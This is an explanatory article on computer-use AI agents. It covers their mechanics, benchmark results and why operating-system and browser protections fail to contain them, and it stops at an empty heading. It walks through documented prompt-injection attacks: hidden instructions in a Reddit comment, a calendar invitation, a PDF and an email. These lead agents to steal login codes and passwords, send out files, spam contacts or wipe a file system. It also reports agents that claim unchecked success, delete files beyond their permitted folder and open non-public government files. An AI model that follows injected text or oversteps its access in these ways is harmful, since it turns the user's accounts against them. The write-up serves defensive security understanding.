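# Computer-use AI agents: what they can do and why their security lags behind

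## What is a computer-use agent, and what does it add to what an AI can do?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen. It reads the screen, usually from screenshots, and clicks, types and scrolls, so it can use almost any program that its user can. It uses the same kind of large language model that answers questions in a chat window, one that accepts images as well as text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, all offer such agents, and Microsoft's Copilot has similar functions.

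A language model on its own only produces text. To look up an appointment or send a message, it needs a link to other software. This is usually a connector, which is a structured connection to one service, such as a mail or calendar account. Somebody has to build each connector, and the service has to offer a programming interface (an API) for it to call. A lot of software, such as old accounting packages and internal company dashboards, has no API and is designed for a person using a mouse. A computer-use agent works through the screen instead, so it can use programs that nobody prepared for it. It also acts as the user, with the user's accounts already open, which is where most of the security problems with these agents begin.

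### How the agent works through a task

Anthropic's 2025 developer documentation describes the mechanism, which is fairly simple. Suppose a bookkeeper has a supplier's invoice open as a PDF and wants its figures in an accounting program that has no connector. She types, "Enter this invoice as a new bill." The process then goes roughly like this.

1. The program that runs the agent sends the model her sentence, together with a description of the tool it may use, including the width and height of the display in pixels.
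2. The model asks for a screenshot. The program takes one and sends back the image.
3. The model picks out the supplier, date and total from the picture of the invoice, finds the "New bill" button, and replies with a short structured request: left click, at these two coordinates.
4. The program turns the request into a real mouse click and returns a new screenshot, which now shows an empty form.
5. The model asks for a click in the supplier field, then for some typed text, then for the Tab key, and so on down the form, checking new screenshots as it goes.
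6. When the picture shows a saved bill, the model answers in ordinary text without a further request, and the process stops.

Anthropic calls this back-and-forth, which continues without user input, the agent loop. The first version of its tool had five actions: take a screenshot, click, type, press a key combination, and move the pointer. Later versions added scrolling, dragging, the other mouse buttons, and waiting. Anthropic's sample code limits the loop to ten rounds by default, to keep the bill down if the agent goes wrong.

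The model sends requests for mouse and keyboard actions, and the surrounding program carries them out, so limits that a developer writes into that program apply regardless of what the model outputs. The model has to guess coordinates from screenshots, so its accuracy depends on their quality. Anthropic advised developers to keep the display at or below 1280 by 800 pixels because shrinking a larger image reduces accuracy. The model had trouble with dropdown menus and scrollbars, and keyboard shortcuts often worked better.

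Claude also sometimes assumed an action had worked without checking. In the bookkeeper's case, the accounting program might respond to a click on "Save" with a warning that an invoice with this number already exists. An agent that does not check the next screenshot will report that the job is done even though the invoice was not saved. To remedy this, Anthropic instructed the model to take a screenshot after every step and judge whether the step had succeeded.

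### Connectors, browsers and the whole screen

An agent that can use the screen sometimes uses other tools instead. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that in Claude Cowork, a mode for handing over office work, Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and uses the screen when neither will work. Pulling messages through a connector to the chat service Slack takes seconds, while clicking around in Slack to find them takes much longer and goes wrong more often.

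OpenAI has divided things up a little differently in Codex, which began as a coding agent and now operates other programs too. Huxiu's *Codex三种电脑操作能力解析* (2026), drawing on an essay by the OpenAI engineer Jason Liu, ranks its methods by how much they open up. The narrowest is a browser inside the Codex app, which has none of the user's cookies or logins and suits public pages and web development. A plug-in for the user's own Chrome browser inherits every login there. Control of the whole screen is the widest, and OpenAI wants a person present when such a task touches money or private data. Put together with Anthropic's scheme, the options look like this:

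| Way of acting | What it can reach | Whose access it uses | Speed and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | One service, through the operations its builder provided | A permission the user gave for that service | Fastest, fewest errors |
| Separate browser | Web pages that need no login | None of the user's | Slower than a connector |
| User's own browser | Any site the user can open | The user's cookies and open sessions | Slower than a connector |
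| Whole screen | Any program with a window, including browsers | Whatever is open or signed in on the machine | Slowest, most errors |

The screen is a poor choice wherever another route exists. Its value lies in the cases where none does, such as the bookkeeper's.

In a hands-on trial from the week of Claude's desktop launch, かわさき (2026), in *CoworkのComputer useとDispatchはどこまで使える*, gave Cowork a folder of financial data and asked for a profit-and-loss statement in Excel. Cowork produced it with its own file-handling tools, without opening Excel, and operated the spreadsheet through the screen only when the reviewer insisted. Vendors also restrict what agents can do in some programs. In the trial, Claude could click but not type in a terminal, the window where users type commands to the operating system. Codex cannot control the Mac's Terminal, its own app or system windows with administrator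 rights, according to Astera's *OpenAI научила Codex управлять Mac даже с заблокированным экраном*. Such restrictions still leave gaps, since Claude could delete files outside the shared folder in the same trial by using Finder, the Mac's file manager.

### From a developer's test machine to the user's own desktop

Anthropic released computer use to developers in October 2024 as a beta feature of its API. Its 2025 documentation advised developers to run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, keep account logins away from it, and limit its internet access to a list of approved domains. The sample set-up gave the agent its own Linux desktop in a container, with Firefox and LibreOffice installed and little of value on it.

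OpenAI released its first products in 2025, starting with Operator in January and ChatGPT agent in July. In October it released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model for web browsers and the interfaces of Android phones, the same month. Beebom's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5 Computer Use* gives the model's score on WebVoyager, a test of web tasks, as 88.9%, against 87% for OpenAI's agent. By spring 2026, Microsoft was trying out a computer-use function in Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents, according to heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code*.

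According to its *Release notes*, Anthropic gave Claude access to users' own machines in stages. Claude in Chrome, an extension that acts in the user's browser, reached all paying subscribers in December 2025. Cowork, which works on local files from inside an isolated virtual machine, followed in January 2026. From 23 March 2026, subscribers to the individual Pro and Max plans could let Claude open programs, point and click on their actual desktops, at first only on Macs. This was a larger change, since it left out the isolated machine that Anthropic had recommended to developers. It did so because the feature was meant to use the programs and accounts the customer already had.

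OpenAI made the same move within weeks. In April Codex gained background computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* (2026). The agent sees, clicks and types in Mac programs with its own cursor, several agents can run side by side, and the person can carry on working. By May, Astera reports, Codex could do this on a Mac with a locked screen, taking instructions from the owner's phone. In July OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, which Hale's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work, an AI tool capable of handling workloads* (2026) describes as a new agentic interface for ChatGPT on desktop, mobile and web.

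Claude gained the ability to work in the background on a Mac at the start of September. According to *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (Gangwar, 2026), Claude mostly leaves the pointer and keyboard alone, asks once per session before taking over the full screen, and waits for the user to stop typing. This is convenient, but a user who would have seen the pointer move by itself in March now has to check deliberately to see what Claude is doing.

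Two releases in November 2026 brought desktop control to more people. Appleosophy's *Gemini app on Mac gains support for computer use* (2026) reported on 19 November that paying subscribers in the United States could have Gemini operate programs on their Macs. According to Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, the agent works in programs the user has chosen, in an isolated background window with a live preview. Google suggests, among other uses, having it read weights and addresses from PDFs on the machine and fill in shipping forms, which is close to the bookkeeper's task. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Business Plans*, reports that on 20 November Anthropic began a beta for its Team and Enterprise plans, which stays off until an organisation's owner switches it on. The agents were now available on office computers, where the data on the screen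 often belongs to somebody else.

### How competent the agents are

For some time, the usual benchmark was OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in real desktop environments. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as covering Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. Scores were low in its first years, but Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised edition of the test. The tasks are small, comparable to the bookkeeper's single invoice. A person needs a median of about two minutes to complete one, and an agent needs about 30 steps.

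XLANG Lab and its collaborators built a successor to find out what happens with longer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One of them is an expense claim, and it shows how far real office work is from copying three figures. The agent has to:

- follow a policy document and operate an old reimbursement portal;
- work out the right amount from messy receipts, and match them against a mailbox and a bank account;
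- find the employee's details in an earlier report;
- notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim;
- ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

The researchers host the websites themselves and simulate the user, so that every agent meets the same mailbox and can put questions to someone. Each agent gets up to 500 steps. These are the best results for each model:

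| Model | Workflows fully completed | Average partial score | Cost per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9%* | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | about $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | about $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | about $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | about $4 |

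*Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher, 49.1%, when it took one action at a time, but then finished only 13.9% of the workflows.

Opus 4.8 cost $72 per attempt and succeeded one time in five, so each workflow it finished cost roughly $350. Models did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of tasks of under 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison finished any task of more than 163 minutes.

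The XLANG team found that agents carry out individual actions well but fail because they lose track of the task. They drop a constraint the user stated, miss information that arrives while they work, guess when they should ask, and skip the final check. They spend under 7% of their effort detecting and fixing their own errors. The agents also avoid the graphical interface when they can. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the graphical interface.

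OpenAI has since reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. This appears to be a partial score, so it almost certainly doesn't mean that agents have gone from completing 20.6% of workflows to completing nearly three in four. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a later agent system built for such tasks, explains that binary accuracy counts a task only if its final score is 1, while partial accuracy is the average of the fine-grained scores over all 108 tasks. The fine-grained scores come from checkpoints, about 27 per task, and an expense claim with every attachment in place but the wrong amount can pass most of them.

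A little algebra shows how much the partial score leaves open. Write *b* for the share of tasks an agent finishes and *u* for its average score on the tasks it does not finish. The partial score is then

*p* = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *u*.

Opus 4.8 had a partial score (*p*) of 0.548 and finished 20.6% of its tasks (*b* = 0.206), so it averaged about 0.43 on the tasks it didn't finish (*u*). If Astra also averaged 0.43 on its unfinished tasks, a partial score of 0.726 would mean that it finished about 52% of all tasks. If it averaged 0.60 on them, it would have finished about 32%. Either rate would be a large improvement on June, but the difference between them would matter to anyone using the product.

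The like-for-like comparison is between 72.6% and 54.8%, though scores on the same benchmark can come from different set-ups. *LongHorizon-Harness* gave its agent a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, and used a different model from the XLANG team's to grade answers and simulate the user. The 20.6% score dates from June 2026. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, and at least one of them has probably beaten that score.

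These agents can operate programs well enough to do nearly anything a user could do in a few minutes, but they don't reliably notice when a long task has gone off course. For security, that combination matters more than their exact success rate.

### What a logged-in desktop exposes

When the agent works on a person's everyday computer, it works among everything that person has left open or signed in. On an ordinary office machine that includes:

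- **Open sessions.** Mail, chat, cloud storage and company systems stay signed in for days or weeks. The agent needs no password to use them.
- **Files.** The agent can get at whatever an approved program can open.
- **Messages.** These contain other people's private information, and also password-reset links and one-time login codes, which can open further accounts.
- **Saved payment details.** A browser or shop account that remembers a card turns a purchase into a few clicks.
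- **Other devices.** Huxiu describes Codex operating a phone through iPhone Mirroring, which shows the phone's screen on the Mac.

Anthropic says that computer use has no sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach) between Claude and the user's applications. Claude asks before it uses each program for the first time, and Anthropic blocks some investment and cryptocurrency programs by default. It advises users to keep Claude out of banking, healthcare and government applications and to close sensitive files beforehand, since a screenshot captures whatever is visible. Menow, a French technology site, notes that Claude keeps the screenshots with the conversation. If Claude clicks a link in an approved mail program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot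 stop the link from opening.

An agent may also follow instructions that don't come from its user. The bookkeeper's invoice came by email from outside the company, and somebody could have added a line in small grey type saying that the supplier's bank details have changed, with instructions to update the record and send a copy of recent statements to a certain address. The bookkeeper would probably overlook the line, or find it odd and ring the supplier. The model receives it in the same screenshot as the figures it is supposed to copy, and may treat it as part of its task.

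This is prompt injection, in which text or images cause a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is *indirect* when the instructions are in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. The attacker then doesn't need to type anything to the agent or break into the computer. Anthropic acknowledged in its developer documentation that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands it finds in content, even against the user's instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to resist such commands and runs a separate check on screenshots that can make Claude stop and ask the user. In its guidance for organisations, updated for the November 2026 release, Anthropic still described the risk as "non-zero".

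The harm a successful injection can cause depends on the agent's blast radius, which is the most damage the agent could do if someone fooled it or it went wrong. Suppose the accounting program did have a connector, but one that could only create draft bills. The grey line could then spoil a draft, which the bookkeeper might catch on review. If the agent worked in her own browser, the same line could lead it to her webmail and the company's bank. With access to the whole desktop, the agent could also reach the files in every program she has approved. The model is equally easy to fool in each case, but the possible loss ranges from a spoiled draft to a theft.

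None of this requires an attacker. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* guessed at missing information when they could have asked for it. On a live desktop, an agent that guesses wrong acts on that guess using the bookkeeper's accounts.

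## Why do the protections of operating systems and browsers not cover these agents?

The bookkeeper's computer already has built-in protections. The operating system keeps other account holders out of her files, programs need permission to turn on the camera, and the browser stops one website from reading another's data. These protections mostly depend on identifying who is making a request. A computer-use agent works through her account and her open programs, so the computer treats the agent's actions as hers, even when it is acting on a line in a stranger's invoice.

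### Programs run with the user's authority

When the bookkeeper starts a program, the operating system runs it under her account. If the program tries to open a file, the system checks whether her account may open it, but not whether she wants it opened just then. This works well enough for ordinary software, since an accounting program does what its developers programmed it to do, and she can choose which developers to trust.

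Newer operating systems place some limits on individual programs. On a Mac, for instance, a program needs separate permissions to record the screen and to control other programs. But an agent that works through the screen needs both, and once the user has granted them, they aren't limited to a particular task.

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) examined OpenAI's Operator and several other agents and found that they inherit the full authority of the session they work in. The system treats even a click in the wrong place as a valid action. Downstream services, such as a mail server or a bank, can't reliably distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, so the logs of an attack may look like ordinary use.

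This breaks a requirement that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose design principles security engineers still use. A system must check every access to every object, which only works if it has a foolproof way to identify where each request comes from. On the bookkeeper's machine, the operating system attributes a click to her account whether she made it herself or the agent made it after reading a malicious email.

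### Permission dialogs

A permission dialog is supposed to let the user decide what a website can do. Its designers assumed that the user would read it and that only the user could click the button. But an agent can click "Allow" like any other button it finds in a screenshot. If a website asks to use the microphone and the dialog blocks the agent's task, the agent may well click it. The browser then records the user's consent and often remembers it for later visits. Browsers also block some functions, such as opening a new window, until the user has clicked or pressed a key, and an agent's click can satisfy that rule too.

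Agents can't operate some dialogs. Windows normally shows its administrator prompt on a separate desktop where ordinary programs can't click, and Codex cannot operate Mac system windows with administrator rights. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) want browser makers to similarly reserve certain sensitive actions for real users.

Companies that sell agents add their own confirmation prompts, which do go to the user. But the model often decides whether a step is risky enough to need one, and Jones and colleagues got agents to skip the prompt.

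### The same-origin policy

The same-origin policy is the browser's rule that a page from one website may not read or alter a page from another. An origin is, roughly, a site's address. Suppose the bookkeeper has her webmail open in one tab and an unfamiliar site in another. Her browser runs the unfamiliar site's code but won't let it read the webmail page or the cookies that keep her signed in. The rule also covers frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, as advertisements often are. Browsers have had the rule since 1995, according to the University of Washington. It is a large part of why people can visit almost any website without much risk.

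The same-origin policy restricts code that comes from websites, but a browser agent is part of the browser or an extension to it, and the user may want it to read several sites and carry information between them. A malicious page can therefore get around the policy with text that tells the agent to open the webmail tab, copy what it finds there, and type it into a form on the malicious page. The browser doesn't block these actions because the user could do each of them by hand.

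Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how far seven AI browsers and browser agents allow this. In January and February 2026, they built test pages on which a fictional Alice lists the animals she likes, embedded some of the pages in others, and asked each agent about them. They also put instructions on a page and told the agent to do what the page said. This is a very mild form of prompt injection, because the user asks the agent to follow the instructions.

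| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Reads masked passwords | Typed text because the page told it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | After asking | No | After asking |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
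| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The researchers showed that when Atlas is in Agent Mode, a page can steal the contents of a frame from another site, and a frame can steal from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because the frame could be an advertisement on a page full of private information. Sites that hold private information usually refuse to let other sites embed them, which makes the first attack harder.

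Claude, Gemini and Comet met the other conditions for the attack but refused to follow the instructions on the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection. The experiment did lack one, though other researchers had already produced one against Comet.

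The agents that respected the boundary between frames could do very little. Firefox passes the model only some text from the page when the user clicks a "Summarize page" button. Copilot reads other open tabs freely, but it can't type or click on a page, which leaves an attacker with fewer ways to get the information out.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than the web. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a program, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had allowed it to write there. The same directory held the billing records, in a file called BILL.

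One customer gave (SYSX)BILL as the name of the debugging file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it write, and Tymshare lost its billing records.

Hardy could not trace the problem to a faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission for SYSX and whatever it inherited from the customer, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. He called the compiler a confused deputy. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have had no capability for it.

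An agent that reads a malicious page while its user is signed in to mail is in much the same position. In August 2025 Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, demonstrated this on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag, and had a user click the button that summarises the page. Comet's assistant then did the following:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
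2. It started a new login with that address, so that Perplexity emailed a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the original Reddit comment.

The assistant used its access to the victim's mail for the benefit of the commenter, who had none, much as the compiler used its access to SYSX for the customer. Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" against such attacks. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* describes demonstrations from August 2026 in which the security firm Zenity exploited the same gap.

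The problem is harder to fix in an agent than it was in the compiler. The compiler had separate code for writing statistics and for writing debugging output, so a programmer could have attached the right authority to each. But a model processes the user's request and the Reddit comment together to produce its next action, and the program around it can't tell which of the two led to that action.

### Least privilege

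If nobody can be sure that an agent won't be tricked into misusing its privileges, it makes sense to give it fewer of them. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program should run "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it also suits an agent that guesses when it should ask. Summarising a Reddit page requires only read access to that page. If Comet's assistant had been limited to that access, the hidden comment could have spoiled the summary, but the assistant could not have reached Gmail.

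It is hard to work out what access an agent needs, because its job is whatever the user just typed. A compiler's job hardly changes, so someone can list the files it has to write. Google tries to confine Gemini in Chrome to sites related to the task, using what it calls Agent Origin Sets, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner find it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or how well that decision would withstand a malicious page.

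Convenience features can also weaken an agent's isolation from the user's accounts. Cowork's built-in browser is separate from the user's own logins and tabs, which is good practice. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* page, she can import her cookies to stay signed in, which gives the agent access to those accounts again.

### What is different about a screen

A browser tracks which site each part of a page came from, and a mail program records the address each message came from. A screenshot doesn't preserve this information, so the supplier's invoice, the accounting program's buttons and a colleague's chat message reach the model as a single image. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software environments as "mixed-trust by default", since the same stream of input can contain the user's wishes, harmless labels and an attacker's text.

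The same-origin policy stops a page's code from reading a frame from another site, but an agent can get round this by reading a screenshot, which includes whatever the frame displays. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude could describe only the visible part of such a frame, which suggests that they were reading it from a screenshot.

An attacker can also put instructions in an image, which the agent reads from a screenshot. A filter that searches a page's code for suspicious text will miss words that exist only as pixels, as Jones and colleagues point out. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reports such an attack on Comet, using text that a person would not notice.

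Clicks cause a different difficulty, because they carry so little information. With a connector, the request to enter the invoice might look like this:

`create_draft_bill(supplier="Acme", total=1250)`

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, explain that a request in this form names its operation, so the service can check who is calling, validate the details and apply a policy. Through the screen, the same step might be:

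`left_click(640, 410)`

When an agent clicks at a set of screen coordinates, the click may save a draft or pay a supplier, depending on whether "Save draft" or "Approve payment" is under the pointer. A security program that receives only the coordinates can't enforce a rule such as "never approve a payment". It would have to interpret the screen to do so, and it could make the same mistakes as the agent.

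The screen can also change between the agent's screenshot and its click. If a window pops up in that interval, it may receive a click meant for something else. An attacker can cause this with a button that loads late or an invisible layer over a harmless button. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the agent checks the screen at one moment and acts at a later one. People sometimes click on the wrong pop-up too, but they are usually watching the screen when it appears.

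### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Software engineers have met text that turns into commands before, and the best-known case has a clean solution. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up suppliers by pasting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Acme'`

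If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` in place of Acme, the first quotation mark closes the name early, and the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every supplier. Developers can prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with a parameterised query. They write the command with a gap, `WHERE name = ?`, and send the visitor's text separately as the value to fill it. Nothing the visitor types can become part of the command, so the database looks for a supplier named `' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

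In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that it is dangerous to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. A database treats instructions and data differently, so a developer can enforce the separation. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software breaks its input, and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the untrusted part and training the model to give it less weight, but nothing inside the model enforces the separation between instructions and data.

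After their attack on Comet, Chaikin and Sahib suggested that the browser should clearly separate the user's instructions from the page's contents. The software developer Simon Willison replied, "If only it were that easy!", since the model receives both joined together. Chaikin and Sahib had partly allowed for this, because they also said that once a model has seen an untrusted page, the browser should treat its output as potentially unsafe and check it independently.

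David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy did with capabilities, but they can only make attacks on a model less likely and less harmful. He is writing about current models, and thinks there is "a good chance" that no complete remedy will come, though he doesn't rule out a better architecture. Until there is one, he advises developers to set fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

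He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is clearly right for a stranger's email, since no company lets strangers operate its internal tools.

The rule would stop the bookkeeper's agent from doing the task it was given, which was to enter a supplier's invoice in her accounting program. The supplier isn't allowed to enter bills there, so an agent that has just read the invoice shouldn't be allowed to either. A connector that only lets the agent create drafts would be a workable compromise, but an agent that controls the mouse can click any button the program shows her.

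### Claude Cowork's folder limits

Claude Cowork has several of the limits that this reasoning calls for, but screen control bypasses them. The code that Claude writes runs in an isolated environment. This was originally a virtual machine on the user's own computer, but new tasks for individual subscribers now run on Anthropic's servers by default. The user chooses which local folders to connect, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes a permission system that enforces this choice. Claude can read, change and delete files in these folders, but it must ask before deleting anything permanently.

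In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* still warned that when Claude controls the screen, it clicks and types "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". Claude still asks before it uses each application, but through an approved one it can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders, and the protection against permanent deletion does not apply. Even after the move to Anthropic's servers, computer use still reaches the user's machine through the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

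Suppose the bookkeeper connects only her Invoices folder and approves Excel. If Claude tries to open the payroll file with Cowork's own file tools, the permission system blocks it because she hasn't connected the Payroll folder. But if Claude clicks "File" and "Open" in Excel and picks the payroll file, the request bypasses that system. Excel requests the file from the operating system, which checks the bookkeeper's account and opens the file, so Excel has become a confused deputy too. In the March trial of Cowork, Claude deleted files outside the shared folder the same way, through Finder.

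Anthropic acknowledges that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude reads or does. It says an injection can succeed only if Claude can read content from outside the sources the user trusts and can take actions that could harm the user. An organisation can remove the second ability when Claude works through a connector. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365, for example, can't send email until an administrator turns on its write tools. Screen control needs both abilities, because the agent has to see the screen to know where to click.

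## What harm has been shown, with and without an attacker?

Security researchers have repeatedly shown that someone who controls a web page, an email or a calendar invitation can make an agent steal data or misuse accounts. Confirmed losses to ordinary users are still few. Agents have also caused trouble without an attacker. In June 2026, for example, a model that OpenAI was training opened non-public files on an Australian government website.

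### An early attack on Claude

The first demonstrations date from October 2024, the month Anthropic released computer use to developers. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) describes one from the security company HiddenLayer. Martin added a command to delete every file on the system to a PDF of setup instructions, then asked Claude to follow the document, as an unsuspecting user might. Claude recognised the command as dangerous and stopped. When Martin revised the PDF and repeated the request, Claude wiped the file system.

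The attacker controlled one PDF, and Claude could run any command it typed. No mechanism outside the model separated the user's request from the PDF's text. The damage stayed inside Anthropic's Linux test container, which a developer can replace in minutes. Martin mentions no fix, only Anthropic's existing warnings to take precautions.

### A calendar invitation and a password vault

By 2026, researchers were attacking products that people used with their own accounts. On 3 March, Zenity (2026), an Israeli company that sells security for AI agents, announced PleaseFix, a set of attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser. The attacker only had to send a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept it, Comet began following the attacker's instructions in the invitation.

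In one attack, Comet looked through folders on the user's computer, opened sensitive files and sent their contents to the attacker. It still gave the user the expected reply about a meeting, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you*. Zenity Labs found that Comet sometimes showed a warning, but only after it had sent the data.

In the other, Comet opened the user's vault in 1Password, a password manager, and sent stored passwords to the attacker. In a worse version, it also changed the account password, which let the attacker take over the whole vault. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, Comet didn't need the user's password because the 1Password browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the user in to the web version automatically. A second login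 factor would have prevented the takeover, but not the theft of individual passwords.

Two boundaries were missing. Comet's agent read files on the user's computer, which an ordinary web page can't do, and it did so on a stranger's instructions. The password manager also treated any action in the unlocked browser as the user's own.

Perplexity rated the file problem critical and changed the browser's code to block the agent's access to local files. David C recommends this kind of fixed limit outside the model. Zenity bypassed the first version of the block. Perplexity shipped a second fix in February 2026, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that the original attack no longer worked. Zenity's project overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, lists two bypasses in total and mentions no fix for the other one.

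1Password said the root cause was in Perplexity's browser. It added settings that turn off automatic sign-in and require confirmation before filling in a password, but users have to enable them.

### Five companies' agents at Black Hat

In August 2026, Zenity presented a larger study at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. It had found more than 20 security issues in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. These are some of the results:

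| Product | What the attacker controlled | What the agent reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email | Gmail, Google Drive, and the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts | Classed the reports as "informative" |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A link under a social media post | WhatsApp contacts, and an Amazon account with a saved card | Strengthened its protections, then retired Atlas |
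| Gemini in Chrome | False entries in the browsing history | The user's Amazon cloud account, where it deleted live servers | Not reported |
| Edge with Copilot | False entries in the browsing history | The user's entire browsing history, which it leaked | Not reported |
| Comet | Content that the agent read | Developer tools on the user's machine, which gave the attacker full control of it | Not reported |

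Each of these agents acted as a confused deputy. Google and Microsoft tried to keep their agents away from programs running on the user's own machine, but Zenity got around those restrictions too.

In the Atlas messaging attack, a user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter through a link posted on X. The linked page contained instructions for the agent. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was already signed in, and sent the same message to every contact. The message invited recipients to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could spread to anyone who asked a similar agent to do it for them. WhatsApp's encryption remained intact, according to Gulf News, but it couldn't prevent the attack because Atlas was using the account as its owner would.

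In another test, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon cart and added a new delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase itself, but not from asking Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, which Rufus did. A check by Amazon that a person had approved the order would have applied in both cases.

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the attack on Claude in Chrome. The attack needed only a malicious email and a user who asked for a summary of the latest messages. Claude can run code on any page it visits, so the attacker could copy the inbox and share every file in the user's Google Drive. To take over the Slack and X accounts, the attacker requested a login or password-reset code and had Claude read it in Gmail. Chaikin and Sahib had used nearly the same method against Comet a year earlier. According to Zenity, the attack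 worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

Zenity told Anthropic about these problems in December 2025 and January 2026, and SecurityWeek reported in August that they were still unpatched. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some vendors responded to such findings with fixes, while others argued that their agents were working as intended. The second position is partly understandable, because customers want the agent to read a page and then act in another account, but it leaves those customers with the risk.

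OpenAI said it had updated Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to the browsing features of the newer ChatGPT app. It had already planned to discontinue Atlas on 9 August, within days of the presentation. The ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension offer similar functions, so the attacks may still work after Atlas is discontinued.

Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming results, and announced $125 million in new funding the same week. Its demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a typical user. Zenity found that Atlas had the strongest protections of the products it tested, but still got past them.

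### A forged click in Claude's Chrome extension

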